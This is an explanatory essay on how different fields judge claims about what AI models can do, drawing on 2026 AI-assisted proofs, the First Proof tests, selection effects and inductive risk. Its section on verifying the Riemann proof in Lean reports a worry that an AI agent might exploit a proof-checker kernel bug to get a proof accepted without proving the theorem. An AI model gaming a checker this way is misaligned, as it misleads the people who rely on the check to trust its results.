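# How Different Fields Judge What AI Models Can Do

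## What it means to say that a model can do something

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do some kind of task, such as proving theorems, writing working programs, or reasoning. Companies make these claims when they release a model, researchers test them, and regulators increasingly write rules that depend on them. Most disputed claims are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many frontier models are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

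AI models have an uneven record. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. But lawyers have filed briefs drafted with AI that cite nonexistent cases, and models still fail some picture questions that people find easy. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this mixture "jagged intelligence" and gives the example of research-level mathematics alongside the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, an error that users reported in 2024.

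Experts look at this record and reach opposite conclusions. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, compares several of their verdicts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that large language models understand language the way people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, said in 2024 that current AI systems were not as smart as a house cat. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in May 2026 Nguyen still treated the disagreement as unresolved. Both men know how engineers build these systems, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they disagree.

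### Five claims in one sentence

Part of the trouble is the sentence "the model can reason", which people use for at least five different claims.

Saying that a model can do a task sometimes means that it has done the task at least once. A single verified success is an existence proof of this, however often the model fails later. Sometimes it means that the model succeeds at a certain rate, which is the share of its attempts on a defined set of tasks that succeed. A judge reading a legal brief needs everything in it to be supported, so one fabricated citation (a reference to a source that does not exist) is enough to refute the claim that the model can write a brief, however good the other pages are.

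Another claim is that the model has the underlying competence. Competence is what a system knows or is able to do, while performance is what it does on a given occasion. A badly worded question can therefore worsen a model's performance without changing its competence. Finally, for some people, saying that a model can "reason" is a claim about mechanism, the internal process that produces its answer. They use the word only if that process is of the right kind.

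An invented example shows how much the meanings of "can do" may differ. A model receives the ferry timetables for a group of islands and has to name the trip that arrives earliest. It copies out the relevant sailings, writes a comparison of the possible routes, and answers. A tester makes up 200 timetables, writes one question for each, and runs every question five times, for a total of 1,000 answers. Half the timetables use the 24-hour clock, and on those the model gets 495 of 500 answers right. The other half use the 12-hour clock, with "am" and "pm" only at the top of the column, and on those it gets 225 of 500 right. In 30 of the right answers, the model rules out another route by quoting a sailing that appears in no timetable. Researchers then look inside the model and find that they can identify its choice of trip before it has compared any routes, and that scrambling the comparison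 doesn't change the choice.

| Claim about the ferry model | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has found the earliest trip | True | One checked answer would do, and there are 720 |
| It finds the earliest trip at least nine times in ten | False | 720 of 1,000 is 72% |
| Nothing it asserts is unsupported | False | 30 right answers quote a sailing that does not exist |
| It has the competence to combine sailings into the earliest trip | True, if reading the clock is not part of that ability | 99% on new 24-hour timetables; nearly all the errors come with the 12-hour clock |
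| It finds the trip by comparing the routes it lists | False | The choice comes first, and the comparison does not affect it |

Small changes to the example would change which claims are true. If the tester had required 70% instead of 90%, the second claim would be true. If every earliest trip in the test happened to go through the main harbour, a model that always picked the harbour route would score 100% without being able to plan a trip. (That test would have poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.) A model that replied "not enough information" to every question would never invent a sailing, but it would never find a trip either. Almost the only reliable connection between the claims is that a success rate above zero implies at least one success.

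People move from one claim to another without noticing, or without saying so. *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes companies that test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announce that the models show "reasoning" or "understanding". In one of its examples, a model solves a set of International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. That reader would be moving from the claim in the second row of the table above to the claim in the fourth.

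### Why the answer changes from run to run

The ferry tester ran each question five times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is usually

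$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the ferry model is copying out a sailing at 7.40 in the evening, and the next token can only be "19", with a score of 2, or "7", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes the correct "19" in 73% of runs. At 0.5 it does so in 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero, practically always. If a run draws "7", the text lists a morning ferry that does not exist, and the model computes every later token from that text.

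A reasoning model does the same thing for longer. Its developers have rewarded it in training for workings that end in right answers, so it may write thousands of tokens before it commits itself. That leaves more places to go wrong, and also more chances to notice a slip and repair it. (The answer comes after the working and the model computes it from a text that includes the working. This doesn't guarantee that the working decides the answer, as the ferry model shows.)

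Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but not all of the variation. Servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, after which two runs may diverge. Many models also run inside a harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and checks its work. If one of those tools is a web search, it may return different pages from one day to the next.

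"Can" describes a spread of possible outputs, and evaluators learn little about that spread from one or two runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticizes evaluators for running each prompt in AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, once or three times at temperature zero. This takes little compute and covers many kinds of risk, but it doesn't estimate how often a model will fail with repeated use. A model that fails one run in ten will pass three independent runs 73% of the time.

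### What kind of evidence, and how much

Nobody checks all five claims every time, and which one a person checks first depends a lot on their training. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared two laboratory sciences, high energy physics and molecular biology, and argued that each has its own "epistemic culture", a way of establishing what it knows that is shaped by both necessity and historical accident.

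In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, her essay on the same two sciences, physicists tell her that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". A measured ratio becomes a result only when combined with theory and a simulation of the detector, and the physicists spend more of an experiment's time on understanding their apparatus than on the data. Molecular biologists, by contrast, mostly don't investigate why a reaction failed. They try several variations and keep whichever works.

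Physics and biology also treat rival theories differently. In early 1991 physicists had about 45 competing sets of functions for the density of particles inside the proton. They preferred to run the analysis with every set and report the spread in the results as an error term. Knorr Cetina remarks that rival theories in biology lead scientists to argue and form groups, but never to calculate an error.

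She does not rank the two. Biologists would tell the physicists that nobody understands a living organism well enough to correct for its faults by calculation, and the biologists' own method has worked well. A programmer and a psychologist differ in a similar way when a model has trouble with ferry timetables that use the 12-hour clock. The programmer reformats the timetables until the model can handle them, while the psychologist wants to know why the 12-hour clock causes errors.

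The comparison is limited, though, because Knorr Cetina's physicists and biologists were studying different things, with methods developed for each. People who judge AI models are all looking at the same thing, but with habits they formed while studying something else. Mathematicians, for example, have standards for judging proofs, and a proof is equally good whoever wrote it. When they judge a model, they have to use those standards to answer a question about the proof's author.

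Epistemic cultures help explain what kind of evidence people ask for, but not how much they need. Philosophers of science have an older argument about the amount. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

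One objection is that scientists could just report the probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of *p* already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. That seems a little hasty, since a person can report a number without being strongly committed to it. Douglas (2000) argues more convincingly in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run the same kind of risk long before they reach a conclusion, in choices that the recipient of the number never sees.

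Her best example is a study of rats dosed with dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats' livers for that study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They reported different tumour counts each time from the same slides. Calling every doubtful growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks too little regulation, while calling them all malignant risks too much. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

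People who grade AI output have to make judgments about borderline output, such as whether a proof with a repairable gap is a success, or whether a real court case cited with the wrong year is a false citation. A success rate reported to one decimal place doesn't show how they made those judgments.

How large a test has to be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, note that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce statistically sound evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. They treat the negative claim as a hypothesis test against a threshold rate. In the simplest version, a model that succeeds at rate $p$ has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of failing $n$ independent trials in a row. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with a 5% risk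 of a false all-clear, a tester needs 299 straight failures. Lowering that risk to 0.1% takes 688. Which risk is acceptable depends on what would happen if the all-clear were wrong.

So two people can agree about all 1,000 ferry answers and still disagree about the model. A tourist who can check the timetable may be happy with it, but a hospital that sends blood by ferry would not be.

### Three kinds of rigor

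Each side in these disputes tends to think it is the rigorous one, but Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor is clarity about terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigor concerns scientific knowledge and requires results to be reproducible, predictable and explainable. Operational rigor means making systems perform reliably in use, largely through benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) and safety procedures. Aircraft engineers can build on well-understood theory, but Nguyen argues that in AI, operational rigor substitutes for that understanding.

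A person can have plenty of one kind and little of another. The ferry tester, with 1,000 scored answers, has done decent operational work but may not know why the clock matters. When a computer has checked a proof line by line, the theorem is established as rigorously as anything in mathematics, but as evidence about the model, the proof is one success among an unknown number of attempts.

Nguyen argues that Hinton and LeCun disagree because they use "intelligence" for different things, Hinton for behaviour and LeCun for reasoning. He thinks a separate word for each would make the debate easier to untangle. This is probably about half right. Separate words would settle a disagreement between someone who has seen a model produce one brilliant proof and someone who has counted its errors. They wouldn't settle one between a tourist and a hospital over whether a model is reliable enough, because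 both mean the same thing by "reliable" but need different amounts of it. Nguyen himself expects conceptual rigor to make disagreements more precise, not to end them.

Mathematicians tend to look for a single verified result, programmers for success rates, and lawyers for citations that all check out. Linguists and cognitive scientists tend to look for controlled contrasts and accounts of the mechanism. But views differ within all five fields. Some mathematicians want success rates on problems chosen in advance, and linguists disagree over whether a test of performance can reveal competence at all. People with the same training can disagree even on a narrow question. When seven pathologists read the rat livers in 1990, they had a new classification system meant to make such judgments clearer, but they still ended up taking a vote.

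## Single verified results in mathematics

Mathematicians rarely need to settle a question by consensus. Each step in a proof follows from the ones before, and a correct proof settles the question no matter how many people failed to find one. The Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials, dates to 1939 (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, after 87 years of failed attempts to prove it, a counterexample short enough for a social media post showed that it was false.

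Few other fields judge results this way. If a drug cures one patient in 300, the other 299 are evidence about the drug. In mathematics, a failed proof is evidence about the person who tried, and perhaps about how hard the problem is, but it doesn't count against a successful one.

Mathematicians tend to judge AI models as they judge each other, by their best work. A hiring committee reads a candidate's theorems and doesn't ask how many ideas the candidate abandoned. This works fairly well for people, because a person can make only so many serious attempts in a career, and somebody who proves a deep theorem can usually also explain it and do easier mathematics in the same area. Neither assumption is safe with a model. A company can run a model thousands of times, so even one that rarely succeeds will probably produce an impressive result.

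A verified result disproves the claim that no model could produce it. It doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, what they cost, how much people helped, or whose ideas it used.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement he knew was a square grid. Since 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, every point well inside a grid with spacing 1 has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, and shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes those distances 1. Larger grids allow distances at which each point has more neighbours, so the number of unit-distance pairs grows slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows.

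In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs at distance one, for a fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In their explicit example, $\varepsilon$ is about $6\times10^{-38}$, which is enough because any fixed positive value contradicts the conjecture.

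The points of a grid are complex numbers $a+bi$ with whole-number $a$ and $b$, and algebra offers many richer number systems. The natural generalization is to take more and more points from one such system. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this gives Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and made the number system more and more complicated. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had thought of doing this when he once looked for a counterexample, but found it too intimidating to pursue.

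Checking the proof took little more than expert reading. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to look at it because he knew the number theory, and he was convinced fairly quickly. Victor Wang remarks that a somewhat longer argument would have been harder to check because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details.

This is strong evidence about the model, which generated the mathematics in one run. The later human work on the file was on the exposition. Timothy Gowers writes that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Arul Shankar read the model's working and found that most of it went into trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. He takes this as a sign of either good intuition or a tendency to pursue unlikely results.

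But "one run" describes the run that succeeded. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result doesn't reveal how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from trawling through whole lists of problems. (Unreported failures are the main reason why some mathematicians now choose test problems in advance.)

The ideas are also hard to trace. The proof relies on earlier work in number theory, and Wood complains that the model's paper doesn't cite all of it properly. If a human author left out those references, colleagues would assume that the author had never seen the work and had reinvented the ideas. A model has probably trained on that work, so a reader can't easily tell whether it reinvented the ideas or retrieved them.

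### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list using only polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or flips space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone close to any point, because nearby inputs always have different outputs. The conjecture was that such a map can also be undone everywhere.

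On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends $(x,y,z)$ to the three numbers

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ at every point, which can be confirmed with routine algebra, and the rest of the check is arithmetic. The input $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ gives $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. For the input $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so the first output is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$, and the other two are zero. Because two different inputs give the same output, the map has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

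In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, on the day it was announced, so readers hardly need to take the proof on trust.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao considers how anyone could have found the counterexample and concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find it. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. More than a thousand of the determinant's coefficients had to cancel, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

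That rules out the least interesting explanation of the model's success but doesn't provide another. The formula doesn't show how many candidates Claude discarded or how much computing that took. Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with "work leading to" the map, which could mean anything from a useful suggestion to the entire construction.

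### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, has real part ½, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers. The function's zeros govern how the primes are spread out. The proof that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check the way the nine had checked the unit distance proof.

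Alpöge and Claude had written the proof in Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs. A fairly small program, the kernel, accepts a Lean proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things the maintainers had to establish, using criteria from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

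Reviewers began by checking the formal statement, which can be wrong even when it looks right. In Buzzard's example, Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean as the claim that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement and would reject any proof of it. A more common problem is code that proves something other than the advertised result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, though he adds that OpenAI never claimed that it did. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check, because Mathlib already contained a short version that experts had vetted.

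Next, the code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores.

The communities then had to show that the theorem at the end of the library was the one stated in Mathlib. They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the library's theorem.

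Finally, the proof had to be valid, and a bug in the kernel could let an invalid one through. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents found several such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an agent try this unless asked to. The remedy is to run several checkers written by different people. One checker used on the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, so its check of Claude's proof might not seem independent. But Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* also running nanoda, a checker with a separate history, which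 accepted the proof after 28 minutes.

But few people, if any, can yet explain why the theorem is true. Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own checks, has been writing a human-readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its second draft is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. Five days after the release, the Lean proof had a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed.

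The proof shows that Claude can contribute decisively to a problem that mathematicians had long failed to solve, but the code doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he steered the project towards the right approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He is an expert who had prepared for this problem since his student days, and it is unknown whether Claude would have succeeded with a weaker guide or none. The argument also builds on earlier human work, since Alpöge traces it to a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. When the proof was announced, Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, as a blogger complained that day in Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT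 plan* (2026).

### Who did the work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company said about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) soon listed the result among theorems with formal proofs.

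A dispute over credit followed. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Alpöge. OpenAI denied having seen that work and said that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) attributes the result to mathematicians using "an opaque combination" of models from both companies, which is hard to reconcile with 10,000 agents working on their own.

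Anyone can download a formal proof and check it with a Lean kernel, but the check doesn't show whether a model found the proof alone. The answer depends on what was in the training data, who chose the problem, what the prompts contained, and what the staff had heard about the problem in conversation. The AI company holds most of this evidence, and some of it isn't written down.

The help could also be very small. In his comments on the unit distance proof, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His first hint for that problem is "Look for a counterexample". Although this only answers a yes-or-no question, he counts it as more than one bit of information because hardly anyone, himself included, had thought of looking for one. If so, learning that a good mathematician is making progress with a certain method could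 shorten a search enormously. Finding no equations in any of the prompts would therefore not show that the model worked alone.

People can misjudge how much a model did on its own even when they report its work honestly. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, who was working with his friend Liam Price, posted what they believed was the first solution a language model had found entirely on its own to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* also reports that the pair had noticed their model made little headway when told that a problem was open, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. This prompting adds no mathematics, but the model might have failed without it.

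### What a proof is for

Mathematicians also disagree about whether a correct proof is enough. At Harvard, Ahsan Khan holds that a result's validity matters more than its origin, while Wood wants AI to extend people's understanding, not replace it, according to Radar Digital's *Harvard debates mathematical proofs produced by AI* (2026). Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. If reliability is the aim, a formal proof of 17 million lines is better than an elegant proof with a gap.

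Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, asks whether an AI proof has taught us anything new about the problem. For the unit distance problem, his answer is a moderate yes. The disproof showed that number theory is more useful to geometry than people suspected, but it didn't introduce the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. David Bessis, a former mathematician, argues in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) that proofs only a machine can follow may take away the insight that made proofs worth having. François Charton, who works for an AI mathematics company, replies in the same article that software can translate a Lean proof into a form people can read.

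The Jacobian counterexample offers some support for both men. The formula Alpöge announced was correct but explained nothing. Within days mathematicians had found a reason behind it, which Tao retells in terms of multiplication. One can write a cubic polynomial with three different linear factors as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which factor one sets apart, so three different starting pairs give the same product. But after a very small change to one of these pairs, one can still tell from the new product which factor was set apart. Multiplying the pairs is therefore a map that one can undo nearby but not everywhere. Tao had to add a further step to make the set of starting pairs equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and he admits that he has no fully satisfying explanation of why that step works. So understanding can quickly follow a bare answer,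 at least when the answer fits in a post, but it will take longer for the Riemann proof.

Some of the people who build Lean's libraries care about more than correctness. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026) warn against formalizing everything as fast as possible. They expect a careless effort to waste resources at best, and more likely to do lasting damage.

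Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that AI had created a crisis in the field's values and practices. In September he proposed marking some problems as requiring analysis, so that a correct answer alone would presumably not be enough. This seems a sensible way to prevent arguments about whether a result counts, because people would have agreed beforehand on what they wanted from it. But somebody would still have to judge whether an analysis was any good, which a proof checker's kernel cannot do.

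### Which problems models solve

When Gowers heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer stumbling on a counterexample by trying lots of things.

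In August he examined that reaction in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). Nearly all of the most famous problems that language models had solved by then were solved with counterexamples, which suggests that models are especially good at finding them. But counterexamples are hard to define. The obvious definition, an object that breaks a general rule, is too broad. It would cover Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, which nobody would call a counterexample. The theorem can be restated as the existence of a number $N$ beyond which there are no exceptions, and $N$ then breaks the rule that there is an exception beyond every number. Efim Gluskin's 1981 result about distances between geometric spaces has nearly the same logical form, yet everybody regards it as an example.

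For Gowers, the difference lies partly in where the hard work goes. It also depends on what people believed beforehand, since mathematicians call a result a counterexample when it contradicts a statement they had good reason to expect to be true. One of OpenAI's August results, about colouring networks, was a counterexample for colleagues who expected the opposite, but not for Gowers, who had leaned towards the right answer years before. Because the category depends on the audience's expectations, it can hardly explain what a model is good at.

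Gowers's explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts. This helps more with problems where one tries fairly standard ideas until something works than with problems where the possibilities branch so fast that even a computer has to abandon most of them early. For the second kind, mathematicians rely on a "nose" for whether they are making progress, which Gowers thought the models didn't quite have yet. He would read in ChatGPT's replies that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but no longer did after it had happened five times.

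He supports this by noting that experts are often amazed at first and then decide that the approach wasn't so novel. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because most solutions seem less novel once one has read them. Tsimerman, who had tried the unit distance problem himself, warns against calling a finished proof obvious.

The Riemann proof came three months later and is not a counterexample under any definition. It might still fit Gowers's account if Alpöge supplied the nose for promising ideas and Claude supplied the stamina. Claude may also have acquired such a nose itself, which Gowers thought could happen within a year or two. He proposed that a sign of this would be a proof whose method is surprising at first but later seems natural. Nobody can apply that test yet because mathematicians are still trying to read the proof.

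### From one hard problem to reasoning in general

Whether these results show that the models reason well in general depends first on why the problem was hard. According to Bloom, for a person to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on it, try to refute what Erdős believed, expect exotic number systems to help, and know the right part of number theory. Each of these is unusual, and the combination was rare enough to leave the problem open for 80 years. Wood believes that if someone had assembled the right experts and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. If she is right, the problem was hard mainly because of how mathematicians divide up their work.

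That can't be said of the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of specialists had worked on using every approach they could think of. It is also less open to the suspicion that people pick out whatever AI happens to solve and call it important afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named this problem for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. His argument is a good reply to the charge of cherry-picking, but it leaves open how many attempts the proof took.

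Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalize to anything that one can definitely test. In mathematics, a model can be wrong 999 times out of 1,000 and still be very useful, because a computer can check its proofs and reject the wrong ones. A person who asks the same model for advice about a lease gets one answer and has no such way to check it. The two tasks require some of the same abilities, so a model that can prove hard theorems is probably better at reading leases than one that can't. But a single proof can't show how much better, because that depends on how often each model reads leases correctly.

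Unlike a human discoverer, an AI model may not know the result it discovered. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that the question had a false premise, since nobody had found a counterexample. The likely reason is that its training data ended before July, and a model doesn't learn from its own discoveries unless someone trains it on them.

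## Success rates on mathematical problems chosen in advance

To find out how often a model solves problems, somebody has to count the ones it fails to solve. Mathematicians don't usually publish those.

In January 2026 Terence Tao warned that people give a misleading picture of AI when they report its successes more often than its failures, a distortion known as a selection effect. Models had begun to solve some of Erdős's problems, and people announced the solutions, but those who tried a model on a problem and got nowhere mostly didn't report it.

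Suppose a company runs a model on 700 open problems, the model solves 14 of them (2%), and the company announces only the solutions. People who follow the news see the 14 successes but not the 686 failures. They would see the same number of successes if the model had solved 20% of 70 problems or 0.2% of 7,000. The number of announced solutions is the success rate multiplied by the number of problems tried, so readers can't work out the rate from the announcements alone.

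A 2% success rate was realistic for AI models in early 2026, when a database that recorded both failed and successful attempts on Erdős problems put the rate at 1–2%. Models are much better now, so that figure is only of historical interest.

When OpenAI released a set of mathematics papers in October 2026, it also disclosed how many problems it had given its model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model was given about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. It claimed full solutions to only 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems, and most of the other results were special cases. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. The lower rate is more likely to reflect a harder list of problems than a decline in the model's mathematical ability, but outsiders can't easily check this when the company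 chooses the problems, runs the model and decides what to count as a result.

### First Proof

Several mathematicians had already tried to take those decisions away from the companies. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had never made the answers public and kept them encrypted while people tried the questions on AI models, so no model could have trained on the answers. Because the mathematicians chose the questions, companies could not pick ones that suited their models.

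In this first batch, the organizers controlled little besides the questions. Anyone could take part for a week, and the organizers neither enforced rules nor graded the solutions. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* states that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment, and that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation should be. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* also quotes the company as saying it sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry.

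Picking the best of several attempts at a problem reintroduces the selection effect. If a model is right one time in five, five independent attempts will include at least one correct proof 67% of the time. If an expert can pick out that proof, the model's success rate will look more than three times as high as it is. Harvard FAS reports that the organizers also found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and couldn't always tell how much the mathematicians had contributed by coaxing the model.

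For the second batch, the organizers founded a nonprofit and ran all the tests themselves. They turned down offers to test the companies' unreleased models because they wanted to measure what the public could use. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from mathematicians who each had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Each AI system had 24 hours and got no human help.

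Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions much as they would journal papers, knowing the solutions only by names such as Ocelot and Badger. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organizers told referees who were in doubt to call an error minor only if they would trust a competent mathematician's correction without checking it. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

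Three of the four systems were harnesses built by academic teams, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

| System | Solutions that passed | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and a timeout fault appears to have spoiled part of Momus's run. The UCLA harness called ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times and cost 41 times as much as a single prompt to the model, but it passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, and one of its proofs used a new approach that impressed the referees.

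Even this carefully run test gives several success rates. Between them, the systems solved 70% of the problems, the best system solved 60%, and 44% of the 39 solutions passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* turned the best system's result into a school grade, which seems unhelpful because it implies an exam that a good student would mostly pass. First Proof didn't measure how many of the ten problems one mathematician could solve in a day, but it's probably not many, since the problems came from ten different fields.

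The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the research behind a problem about lattices, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on a problem in metric geometry, and no system made substantial progress on it.

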